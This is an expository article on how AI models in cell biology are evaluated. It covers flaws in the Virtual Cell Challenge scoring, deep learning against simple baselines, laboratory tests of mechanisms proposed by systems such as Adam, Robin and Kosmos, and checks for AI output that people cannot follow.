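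The **differential expression score** is the share of genes with changed activity that the model identifies. If silencing a gene changes 100 others and the model identifies 60 of them, it scores 0.6. The program adjusts for models that list too many genes.

The **perturbation discrimination score** tests whether a model can tell perturbations apart. The program takes the prediction for one silenced gene and measures its distance from the real effect of every silenced gene in the test. If there are N silenced genes, and r of the wrong ones are closer to the prediction than the right one, the score is

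1 − r / (N − 1)

With 100 genes, if nine of the 99 wrong ones are closer than the correct one, the score is 1 − 9/99, or about 0.91. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

The third score is meant to catch models that make almost the same prediction for every perturbation. Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that such a model can still have a low error, because most perturbations change only a few genes. But it cannot help a biologist choose between two genes, and its average discrimination score is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

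The baseline was a rule of this kind, which always predicted the average effect of the training perturbations. LaPierre's *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, written from a contestant's point of view, describes how the program combined the scores. On each of the three scores, a model got 0 if it did worse than the baseline, 1 if it was perfect, and something in between if it improved on the baseline. The final score was the average of these three results.

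### How larger predictions can score higher

To measure the distance between a prediction and a real effect, the program added up the gaps for all genes. Suppose biologists silence gene A or gene B and measure only two other genes:

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Distance from real effect of A | Distance from real effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect of silencing A | +5 | +1 | | |
| Real effect of silencing B | −1 | +1 | | |
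| Prediction for A | +1 | +5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| The same prediction times ten | +10 | +50 | 5 + 49 = 54 | 11 + 49 = 60 |

The first prediction has the right total size but puts most of the effect on the wrong gene. It is closer to the real effect of silencing B, so it gets the lowest possible discrimination score, 0. Multiplying the prediction by ten raises the score to 1, even though the average error per gene grows from 4 to 27. The enlarged prediction overshoots both real effects on gene 2 by 49, so the score depends only on gene 1, whose activity rises in the prediction but falls when B is silenced.

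Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, found the same effect in real data. They used the measured effects of silencing 115 genes in K562 cells as predictions for H1 cells. With the contest's distance metric, these predictions scored only slightly above 0.5. They scored nearly 0.8 when the team compared only the pattern of increases and decreases, ignoring size. Giving each prediction the same total size as the real effect hardly helped, but enlarging all of them raised the score steeply until it levelled off.

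Liu and colleagues also finished third in the contest, with predictions they had enlarged. They argue that this is not "hacking", because a distance of this kind always reflects both size and direction, and enlarging the prediction makes it depend mostly on direction. They have a point, since the K562 data did contain useful information that the original score missed. But an enlarged prediction no longer estimates how active a gene will be, so a biologist who wanted that estimate could not use it.

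They suggest that the score could ignore effect size, or that the program could rescale every prediction to the size of the real effect before comparing the two. The second remedy is stricter. Neither would test whether a model predicts size correctly, but they consider this reasonable because the measured size of an effect depends heavily on how well the silencing worked and even on how researchers process the data.

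### When a worse error costs nothing

Mean absolute error should have discouraged enlarged predictions, but the Arc Institute reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on it. These models scored 0 on that measure however far they missed the baseline, so teams had no reason to care how large their error was. LaPierre calculates that the winning model's error was more than 37 times the baseline's, yet the lowest in the top ten. Without the floor at zero, all of the top 50 models would have had negative overall scores. The commentary announcing the contest had promised minimum thresholds on all three scores to prevent this kind of imbalance.

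Some contestants exploited the rules more directly. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* (Chu) describes teams that submitted their unperturbed cells as raw counts of RNA molecules and their perturbed cells as logarithms of the counts. A count of 100 then becomes about 4.6, so a gene seems to have lost most of its activity even if the model predicted no change. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that random data sometimes scored better than the top models after such transformations.

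The Arc Institute says that knowing the quirks of the scores was not enough, because teams still needed real biological signals to correctly identify which genes changed. This is more plausible for the final winners, who had to publish a description of their methods, than for the leaderboard, where the scoring could reward random numbers.

The differential expression score was also flawed, because no model could have come close to 1. LaPierre split the real cells for each perturbation into two halves and scored one half as a prediction of the other, which gave only about 0.39. Many of the supposedly changed genes were almost inactive, and one or two stray molecules were enough for the statistical test to count them as changed. A full repeat of the experiment might score a little higher than half the cells did.

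The institute decided that changing the main rules during the contest would be unfair, so it added a Generalist Prize, also worth $100,000, for the best average rank across seven scores among the 50 leading entries. Ranking removes the floor, because a model with an enormous error now places below one with a large error. A team from the biotechnology company Altos Labs won with a neural network that it first trained on about seven million cells.

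Simple methods also did well. LaPierre averaged all the cells for each perturbation and assumed that two genes with similar effects in older data would have similar effects in H1 cells. This entry came 38th overall and tenth in the generalist ranking, and beat every deep learning model LaPierre had tried. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes another successful regression model and reports that even 50 to 100 measurements from closely related experiments can noticeably improve predictions. The overall winner, from BioMap Research, used a large neural network. But the team found that AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three scores, so it also gave the network simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data.

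### Simple baselines against deep learning

Researchers were already debating whether deep learning had any advantage here. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with deliberately simple rules. Their first test used K562 cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single-gene data and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs.

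One of the rules adds the effects of activating each gene alone. If activating gene A raises a third gene's expression by 2 units and activating gene B raises it by 1, the rule predicts a rise of 3 for the pair. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

Adding effects cannot reveal interactions, which are cases where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. None of the deep learning models, which should have an advantage here, found interactions better than a rule that always predicts "no change". That rule finds some by accident. In the example it predicts 0 instead of 3, which counts as predicting that the combined effect is smaller than the sum. Such weakened effects were the most common interaction in the data, and the models mostly predicted them too. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's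 effects, and were usually wrong when they did.

In a second test, the models predicted the effects of silencing genes missing from their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model or the average response in the training data. A linear model that used perturbation data from another cell line was the most accurate. Training on perturbation experiments therefore helped much more than training on large collections of unperturbed cells.

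Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes careless use of the models a less likely explanation. They acknowledge that they used only four data sets, all from cancer cell lines, but other researchers got similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found a simple baseline that outperformed leading deep learning models, and *Systema* found that averages did about as well as established models across ten data sets.

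The main reply is that the scores were at fault. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that common error scores reward models for always predicting the average. If silencing a gene changes 20 of 10,000 genes by one unit each, predicting "no change" gives an average error of 0.002. A model that predicts all 20 changes exactly, but is off by 0.01 on each of the other genes, has an average error of about 0.01, so it scores five times worse despite finding the changes a biologist wants to know about.

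A second problem comes from comparing perturbed cells with untreated ones. If the procedure itself stresses the cells, every perturbation produces some of the same changes, so a model that predicts only this shared stress response will seem to predict each perturbation fairly well. *Systema* deals with this by comparing each perturbation with the others instead of with untreated cells.

The proposed solution, summarised in 2025 workshop slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), is to use scores that clearly separate a positive control from a negative one. A repeat of the experiment can serve as the positive control and the average response as the negative one. If both get nearly the same score, the score cannot show whether a model is any good. LaPierre's test with split cells was such a check. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative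 Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* argues that, when measured with better scores, deep learning does beat baselines that contain no information about the specific perturbation.

The reply is convincing about average error, but it leaves some results unexplained. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result with several other scores, including errors on only the genes that changed most. They also found that three of the models made the same prediction for most genes whatever the perturbation, which no choice of score can cause. Unlike the average response, a rule that adds two measured effects contains information about the perturbation, so a model can predict better than the average response and still do worse than addition.

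The case for deep learning has become stronger since then. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* examined nine data sets and found that simple rules nearly solve about 40% of the individual predictions. No model can improve much on those, so an overall average hides any progress on the rest. CellGemma, a newer model than those in these tests, clearly beat the average response on a score that allows for variation between repeated experiments, as critics of the older scores recommend. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing scores to suit the intended use.

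### The 2026 contest

The second contest was harder. Biologists often want predictions for cells in which they cannot easily silence genes, such as rare cells or cells that do not grow outside the body. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) therefore asked teams to predict responses in cell lines for which the contest gave them no perturbation data.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
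| Cells in the final test | One stem-cell line | Three cell lines, with three others for the leaderboard |
| Training data from the contest | Results for 150 silenced genes | None |
| What teams knew about the test cells | Their normal state and those 150 results | Only their normal state |
| Silenced genes in the final test | 100 | 300 |
| Scores that decided the ranking | Three | Six |

The Arc Institute explained that a narrow scoring rule "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". With six scores, a trick that raises one is more likely to lower another.

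DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results and summarises the institute's analysis. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263.

Illumina's lead is large, but the order of the next teams means little. The scores of second and seventh place differed by only 0.0198. Teams had to submit predicted single cells, and generating them differently from the same average prediction could shift a score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place. Rankings also changed between the leaderboard and the final, which used different sets of cell lines. FlowState rose from fifth to second, and Xaira fell from second to third.

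The top five teams all started with results from real experiments in other cells and adjusted them for the new cells. Public data for K562 cells already covered 277 of the 300 genes, and data for two other lines covered 298. Xaira had a large neural network trained on more than 37 million cells, but still combined its output with earlier measurements. FlowState used no pretrained network and collected 222 public data sets from 128 studies. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its own Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 cell lines. The rules allowed private data like this, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Illumina's lead came from a better model and how much from more data.

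The institute's analysis found that the models had learned what cell types have in common but not how they differ. When the top ten models on the leaderboard predicted the effect of silencing the same gene in different cell lines, the predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. Noise may explain part of this gap, because it makes measurements look less alike than the underlying responses are. But a model that copies most of its answer from the same earlier experiments would also produce this pattern.

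The models also predicted far too many changes. In the experiments, silencing a gene typically changed 22 to 44 others. Illumina's model typically predicted about 500, and Xaira's 122 to 136. Even if Illumina's 500 included all 44 genes that changed, more than nine in ten of its predictions would be false. A biologist who chose genes for further experiments from those predictions would waste most of the work.

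Results were worst for U-87MG, a line of brain tumour cells. Silencing a gene in these cells typically changed 102 others, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines of the final test. Before the contest, Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale* that larger models would not solve this problem, because the training data cover too few kinds of cells and conditions. The U-87MG results fit their argument, but one unusual cell line is not much evidence.

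The average response is too easy a baseline for this task. A harder baseline uses the measured effect of silencing the same gene in another cell line as the prediction. According to DeepTech深科技, David Burke, who advises the institute on AI, said at the award event that current models do not yet add much information to such a measurement.

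## Laboratory tests of mechanisms proposed by AI

A prediction contest tests whether a model can predict what a cell will do, but not whether its explanation is right. AI systems now also propose explanations, for example, that a certain gene codes for a certain enzyme. Each such proposal contains three claims: the predicted effect occurs, the proposed mechanism causes it, and no rival mechanism explains it.

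Suppose an AI system proposes that a drug slows tumour growth by blocking protein P. If treated tumours grow more slowly than untreated ones, the drug works, but it may be acting on some other protein. To test the mechanism, biologists can give the tumour cells an altered P that the drug cannot bind. If the drug then stops working, it probably acts through P. To rule out a rival explanation, biologists need an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, such as stopping production in the case of the three protein models.

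### Yeast genes for orphan enzymes

An early case is Adam, a laboratory robot that studied baker's yeast and whose discoveries Ross King and colleagues reported in 2009. Its task, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, was to find the genes for "locally orphan enzymes". These are enzymes that biologists know yeast has, although nobody has identified the gene. Adam worked in four steps:

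1. **Find a gap.** Adam's program contained a logical model of yeast metabolism, which states as facts which gene codes for which enzyme and which enzyme carries out which reaction. An orphan enzyme has a reaction but no gene.
2. **Propose a gene.** The program searched databases for yeast genes whose sequences suggested that they might code for the missing enzyme. Each candidate became a hypothesis.
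3. **Plan a test.** The program worked out which metabolites should affect the growth of a strain without the candidate gene.
4. **Run the test.** The robot grew the strain with and without the metabolite and measured how cloudy the culture became, which shows how much the yeast has grown.

*Modeling biomedical experimental processes with OBI* describes one of these investigations from hypothesis to growth curve. The hypothesis is that a gene codes for a particular enzyme. If it does, a strain without the gene cannot make the enzyme's product and may grow poorly. Adding the product should then restore growth, while adding a substance from before the blocked step should not.

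This tests more than whether the gene affects growth, because many genes slow growth when they are missing but only a few of those strains recover with one particular metabolite. However, the growth curves would look the same if the gene coded for a protein that switches the enzyme on, rather than for the enzyme itself. Purifying the protein and measuring whether it carries out the reaction would distinguish these explanations, as Sanghvi and colleagues did with their three enzymes. King and colleagues confirmed Adam's conclusions with further manual experiments.

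The metabolic model behind such proposals did not have to be very accurate. Whelan and King (2008) tested a logical model of this kind on 940 genes in *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast*. It predicted gene essentiality with 81% accuracy, while calling every gene non-essential would have scored 82%. The model beat that baseline at predicting growth on a simple medium, except under the strictest definition of poor growth. A weak model can still suggest good experiments, as long as the experimental results determine which proposals are kept.

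Adam also left a complete record. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* explains that a robot scientist produces a full description of its work as a by-product, because it must be given every instruction explicitly. A biologist who doubts one of Adam's conclusions can go back to the candidate gene, the prediction and the growth curve behind it. LLMs also write down reasons for their proposals, but as with VCWorld, those reasons may not be what produced the proposals.

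### A question with an unpublished answer

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of LLM agents that propose, criticise and revise hypotheses. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the publication of this work in *Nature* in May 2026. The system's best-known test concerns phage satellites, pieces of DNA in bacteria that need a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) to spread. Many carry genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, according to *Mobile Genetic Elements as Key Drivers of Bacterial Evolution and Adaptation*.

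A phage packs its DNA into a protein shell, the capsid, and uses a tail to attach to a bacterium and inject the DNA. One family of satellites, the cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids. Biologists had found these satellites in many species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a tail can usually attach to only a few kinds of bacteria. José Penadés of Imperial College London and colleagues had spent years on the question. Their experiments showed that cf-PICIs take tails from different phages, which lets them reach different hosts.

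Before publishing its result, Penadés's team put the same research question to the AI co-scientist. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the result. Penadés said in Imperial College London's article *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team had deliberately chosen a question it had already explored. The test resembles a contest judged on hidden data, but it has only one question.

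Critics object that the answer was partly available to the AI co-scientist. Its inputs included a 2023 paper by the same team on how these satellites take phage tails to spread. At the time, the team thought that a satellite could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that satellites can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The AI may have reached the answer simply by overlooking the same-cell limit that the team had assumed.

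The objection is strong. The remaining step was small, and one success on a question the team selected cannot show how often the system is right, although it is useful to connect published facts in a way that specialists had missed. Much of the team's time must also have gone into proving the answer, which the AI system did not attempt. A fairer comparison would be to give the same papers to biologists from a neighbouring field and ask for their five best explanations.

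The laboratory results support the mechanism, but they came before the AI system's proposal. Testing the other hypotheses on its list could be more informative. Penadés and colleagues assessed the top five and write that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. If experiments confirm one of those, the team will not have had the answer before the system proposed it.

### A glaucoma drug for another eye disease

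Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, made a proposal that people later tested. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Its LLM agents searched 151 papers and proposed ten possible causes to study. The top-ranked idea concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that swallows worn-out pieces of the eye's light-sensing cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make the epithelium swallow more.

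After another search of about 400 papers, Robin proposed 30 drugs, and an LLM ranked them. The researchers tested the top five on a line of human retinal cells. They added each drug, waited an hour, added tiny beads that glow only in acid, and waited three more hours. A cell that swallows a bead moves it into an acidic compartment, so a brighter cell has probably swallowed more.

One of the five, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase, increased the glow. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

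The measured effect of ripasudil depended on who analysed the data. Robin's analysis agent found a 7.5-fold increase over untreated cells, while a person analysing the same measurements found a 1.75-fold increase. The person had subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that background as minimal, so subtracting it explains little of the gap. A later newsletter article, *put the lab in the loop*, gives the AI figure as 1.89-fold, close to the human one. All three figures are increases, but the two smaller ones are easier to believe.

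The claim that ripasudil beat Y-27632 is even weaker. Ghareeb and colleagues used the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ripasudil's fivefold higher dose could account for the difference. They acknowledge that a proper comparison needs more doses and longer exposure.

Two drugs that block Rho kinase both increased the glow, which is some evidence that the enzyme is involved. But the drugs could share another target, and a drug that made the compartments more acidic would brighten the beads without making cells swallow more of them. Silencing the Rho kinase genes would be a better test. The beads carried bacterial material instead of the photoreceptor fragments that Robin had recommended, because the beads were easier to get.

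To look for a deeper mechanism, the team measured gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The gene *ABCA1*, whose protein pumps fats out of cells, was three times as active after treatment. The paper's abstract presents this as a clue to how ripasudil, a different drug, works. The increase could also have resulted from the cells swallowing more beads, whatever made them do so. If *ABCA1* matters, silencing it should weaken the drug's effect.

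*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work has since appeared in *Nature* with validation in primary human cells, taken directly from donors. That makes the effect more credible, although it is still an effect in a dish. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the FutureHouse team wants further validation before anyone considers ripasudil a viable treatment.

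The article also mentions that some people called the idea obvious in retrospect. Robin's search had found one earlier paper in which Y-27632 improved swallowing in sluggish retinal cells from donors. That result made the proposal less novel than it may seem, but also more likely to be true.

### An audit of 102 statements

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, produces far more claims than anyone could test in a laboratory. Given a data set and a goal, it runs for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers, writes about 42,000 lines of code and summarises its findings in reports. Every statement in a report cites either a paper or code.

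Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The paper gives percentages, from which the counts follow:

| Type of statement | Checked | Supported |
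|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) |

Proposed mechanisms are mostly interpretations, so 57.9% is the most relevant figure. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 19 statements and has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues add that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

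A statement can be supported by a reproducible analysis and still be false of living cells, because the data may be misleading. The overall accuracy of 79.4% is also a poor guide to whether a whole argument is sound. Kosmos typically builds a discovery from about 25 claims, so about five would be wrong at that rate, and the conclusion might depend on any of them. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent evaluations find current agents brittle on realistic analysis tasks.

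One of Kosmos's discoveries shows that an effect can be supported by evidence even when the mechanism proposed for it is not. Kosmos used genetic data to look for blood proteins that influence scarring of the heart. It compared people born with gene variants that raise or lower a protein, which is a little like running a randomized experiment. Kosmos and a human analyst agreed on 31 proteins and both ranked SOD2 first, with higher levels predicting less scarring. Kosmos then proposed that a particular variant changes SOD2 levels by disrupting a binding site for a small RNA, miR-222. Mitchener and colleagues found no such site predicted at that position in the databases they checked. Laboratory tests of the SOD2 proposals were still under way when the paper appeared.

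In another case, Kosmos studied cooled mouse brains and concluded that their cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. The human researchers had reached the same conclusion about recycling from the same data. But the data contained only the amount of each substance at one time, which is not enough to determine rates, as in the k/d example. Mitchener and colleagues accept that Kosmos could not rule out new production.

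Kosmos also invents its own scores, which can be hard to judge. For type 2 diabetes, it ranked gene variants by a formula that gives extra points for experimental evidence that a protein binds the DNA there. The paper reports that the highest-ranked variants have such evidence 3.3 times as often as the lowest-ranked ones, but some of that difference comes from the extra points themselves.

The most original proposal concerns a brain region affected early in Alzheimer's disease. Neurons use proteins called flippases to keep a certain fat, phosphatidylserine, on the inner side of their membrane. If the fat appears on the outside, it signals the brain's immune cells to remove the neuron. Kosmos found that older mice had less RNA for ten flippases in neurons from this region, and more RNA for the removal machinery in the immune cells. It proposed that losing flippases leads to the loss of these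 neurons.

The same trends appeared in data from people with Alzheimer's disease and, more weakly, in another laboratory's mouse data. These checks support the pattern but not the proposed cause, because damaged neurons might reduce many kinds of RNA, including the RNA for flippases, while the immune cells react to something else. Biologists could measure the fat on the neurons' surface, then restore the flippases and see whether more neurons survive.

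The four cases therefore differ in how much of each proposal experiments have tested:

| Proposal | Does the effect occur? | Does the mechanism cause it? | Are rivals excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam: a gene codes for an orphan enzyme | Tested by growing strains without the gene | Tested by adding metabolites | Not by growth tests alone |
| AI co-scientist: satellites take tails from different phages | Tested before the AI proposed it | Tested before the AI proposed it | The team assessed the AI's four next-ranked ideas |
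| Robin: ripasudil helps retinal cells by blocking Rho kinase | Tested in cells, not patients | Partly, through a second drug with the same target | No |
| Kosmos: neurons die because they lose flippases | Pattern found in other data sets | No | No |

### How often a positive result is right

Even a well-run experiment sometimes gives the wrong answer, and how much this matters depends on how many of the tested proposals are true. Suppose that 5% of an AI system's proposals are true. A laboratory tests 1,000 of them with an experiment that detects 80% of true effects (its power) and gives a false positive for 5% of false ones. Of the 50 true proposals, 40 test positive. Of the 950 false ones, 47.5 do as well, on average. A positive result is therefore right in

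40 / (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46%

of cases. If the laboratory repeats the test on every positive, and the two tests are independent, 32 true proposals and about 2.4 false ones remain. Two positive results are right about 93% of the time.

| Share of proposals that are true | One positive result is right | Two independent positives are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |
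| 50% | 94% | 99.6% |

Nobody knows which row of the table applies to any of these AI systems, and the right row probably differs between proposals. The ripasudil proposal belongs well down the table because a drug with the same target had already worked. A mechanism with no hint of it in earlier papers probably belongs near the top, so the most original proposals need the most confirmation.

The second column of percentages holds only if the two tests are independent. Suppose half of the 47.5 false positives come from a flaw that both tests share, such as beads that brighten because a drug changes their acidity. Those proposals will pass the second test too, and a proposal that passes both tests will be right only about 56% of the time. Repeating the test in primary cells with the same beads would not remove this problem. Mitchener and colleagues reran some Kosmos analyses several times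 with their own analysis agent, which can expose random errors but not a mistake that the agent makes every time. The people testing a new system may not be independent either. *OpenScientist* (2026), which introduces an open AI co-scientist for biomedical research, shares at least two authors with the Kosmos paper.

The calculation also applies only to the claim that the experiment tests. A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16, because that result is 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. But if two mechanisms each predict the effect with 80% probability, a positive result multiplies the odds between them by 0.80/0.80, or 1, which leaves them unchanged. Repeating the experiment could make the effect more certain, but it would not favour either mechanism.

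### Unreported failures

Readers can use the table only if they know how many proposals failed. Suppose a team runs independent tests of 20 false proposals, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and if the team publishes only its positive results, a false positive will look like a successful prediction.

Complete records would let anyone estimate the share of true proposals. In the example, 87.5 of 1,000 tests (8.75%) were positive. If none of the proposals were true, 5% of tests would still be positive. Each percentage point of true proposals adds 0.75 points to the positive rate, so the extra 3.75 points correspond to 5% true proposals. Adam's automatic records suit this purpose because they include the experiments that failed.

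Published work on newer systems provides less evidence. The Kosmos paper highlights seven discoveries and mentions that preliminary runs for three of them gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data, but it does not show those results. Ghareeb and colleagues describe two rounds of drug tests for one eye disease, but present Robin's hypotheses for ten other diseases without laboratory tests. Readers would learn more about Robin from the results of testing those hypotheses, whether or not they succeed, than from another success chosen afterwards.

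### Laboratory capacity

AI systems can now propose mechanisms much faster than biologists can test them. Robin proposed 30 drugs in its first round, and researchers tested five treatments. Automation helps most when an experiment is quick and its result is easy to read. Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*, because they all measured the growth of yeast or other microbes. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a more recent example, in which GPT-5 designed experiments to make protein outside living cells in an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The protein glows green, so success is visible at once.

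When laboratory capacity is short, retesting proposals that passed a first test is usually a better use of it than testing new ones. In the example with 1,000 proposals, the second round takes about 88 tests, or 9% more work, and raises the chance that a surviving proposal is right from 46% to 93%.

Inexpensive checks before the laboratory stage also help. Suppose that consistency tests and existing data eliminate half of the false proposals and none of the true ones. The laboratory then has 525 proposals to test instead of 1,000, and a single positive result is right 63% of the time. However, such checks may also discard true proposals that contradict what biologists currently believe.

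Neither measure shortens a slow experiment. Kosmos proposed its flippase mechanism in a run of at most 12 hours, using data from mice up to 28 months old. An experiment that restored the flippases in young mice and followed the animals to 28 months would take about two years.

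## Which checks carry over to AI science beyond human comprehension

Suppose an AI system delivers a million-equation model of a soil bacterium. Many of the equations use quantities that the system defined itself, and no biologist can work out what they stand for. The system concludes from the model that farmers can spread an engineered strain of the bacterium on their fields in place of some fertiliser, and that the strain will die out within ten years without harming other soil life.

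Biologists have some experience checking models that nobody reads in full, such as whole-cell models. But their checks depend on facts about cells, what laboratories can measure and who wrote the model, and some of these facts do not hold for the soil model.

### What each check takes for granted

Consistency tests work because every correct model must obey laws that biologists already know, such as conservation of mass. A program can apply those laws to a million equations, but it needs a record of which symbols stand for substances, and quantities the AI defines itself may have no mass to balance. A weaker test works even then, because some predictions must agree with each other whatever the symbols mean. For example, the predicted growth of a double mutant should not depend on the order in which the user lists the two deleted genes. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tried this approach on a chess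 engine stronger than any human player in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). The engine sometimes gave clearly different chances of winning for equivalent positions, such as mirror images, so people could tell that at least one of the two estimates was wrong without knowing the right answer.

Held-out experiments can show roughly how often a model is wrong, provided that the test cases resemble the model's later uses and the model's author has not seen the results. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would pass all of 300 randomly chosen tests only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 correct predictions in a row suggest an error rate below 1%. This holds however strange the equations are, but only for predictions like those 300. Cai and colleagues call the range of inputs, tasks and conditions in which a model is reliable its "knowledge boundary". They point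 out that any fluent reader can check an LLM's grammar, while the rules a model learns from biological data are largely unknown. This makes it hard to tell whether a good score comes from a general principle or from a shortcut that happens to work on that test.

Benchmark organisms are informative because living things are related. *E. coli* and a soil bacterium inherited much of the same metabolism, so success in modeling one is some evidence about the other. For AI output in general, the nearest equivalent is a set of questions whose answers people already know, but nothing like common descent connects those questions to ones that people are unable to answer.

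Specialists can check modules separately only if they know what each one should do and how it connects to the others. The soil model may have no parts that match a process anyone has studied.

Discriminating experiments need at least two rival models. A program can search for conditions under which their predictions differ, but coming up with rivals is harder. Biologists who don't understand the soil model can hardly think of a good alternative, so they might have to ask an AI system for one, perhaps a system trained on the same papers.

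Hidden-data contests depend least on understanding, but the organiser must be able to obtain the true answer, though not always from a new experiment. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave LLMs the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The LLMs matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This is a clever way to get held-out data without a laboratory, but it would give a low score to a correct idea that no human researcher had in 2026, which is a serious flaw for judging work beyond human comprehension.

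| Check | Why it works for cells | Does it work if nobody can follow the AI output? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency tests | Correct models obey known laws, and their parts have names | Partly. Programs can compare predictions that must agree, but a wrong model can pass |
| Held-out experiments | Test cases resemble later uses, and the author has not seen the results | Yes, for predictions of the kind tested |
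| Benchmark organisms | Related species share much of their metabolism | Weakly. Questions with known answers may be unlike the others |
| Module checks | Specialists know what each module does and how it connects to the rest | Only if someone understands how the output was split |
| Discriminating experiments | Biologists can think of rivals, and an affordable experiment separates them | Yes, if the experiment is affordable, but the rivals may have to come from an AI |
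| Hidden-data contests | The organiser can measure the answer and score it sensibly | Yes, for quick and repeatable measurements |

### Claims that no laboratory can afford to test

Biologists can easily test the soil model's growth predictions, but directly testing the conclusion about the engineered strain would take ten years and release the organism whose safety is in question. Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If the strain damages one field in 10,000, biologists would have to watch about 30,000 fields to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

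Biologists can sometimes test what the same claim implies for an earlier date. For example, they could put the strain in sealed tanks of soil and count the survivors for a year. If the model predicts a tenfold decline and the numbers stay level, that counts against the claim. If the numbers fall as predicted, the remaining nine years are still an extrapolation, and so is applying the result to a field, where earthworms, floods and tractors disturb the soil, unless the biologists add those disturbances to the tanks.

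If there is no suitable experiment, someone has to judge the argument, and if no person can follow it, the judge would have to be another AI system. So far, researchers have mostly tested such judges on work that people can still read. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on proposals for AI safety research, a field where many questions cannot be answered by a quick experiment because they concern AI systems that do not exist yet.

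Four experienced researchers scored each group of LLM-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Other researchers would prefer the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best LLM, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 attempts, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best LLMs on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports a rerun with newer LLMs, in which two others also scored near chance.

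These scores call for caution because the labels are opinions, and nobody ran the proposed research to see which project succeeded. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the 77% depends partly on dropping the pairs that people found hard to judge. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the LLMs used little text for reasoning and could not search the web.

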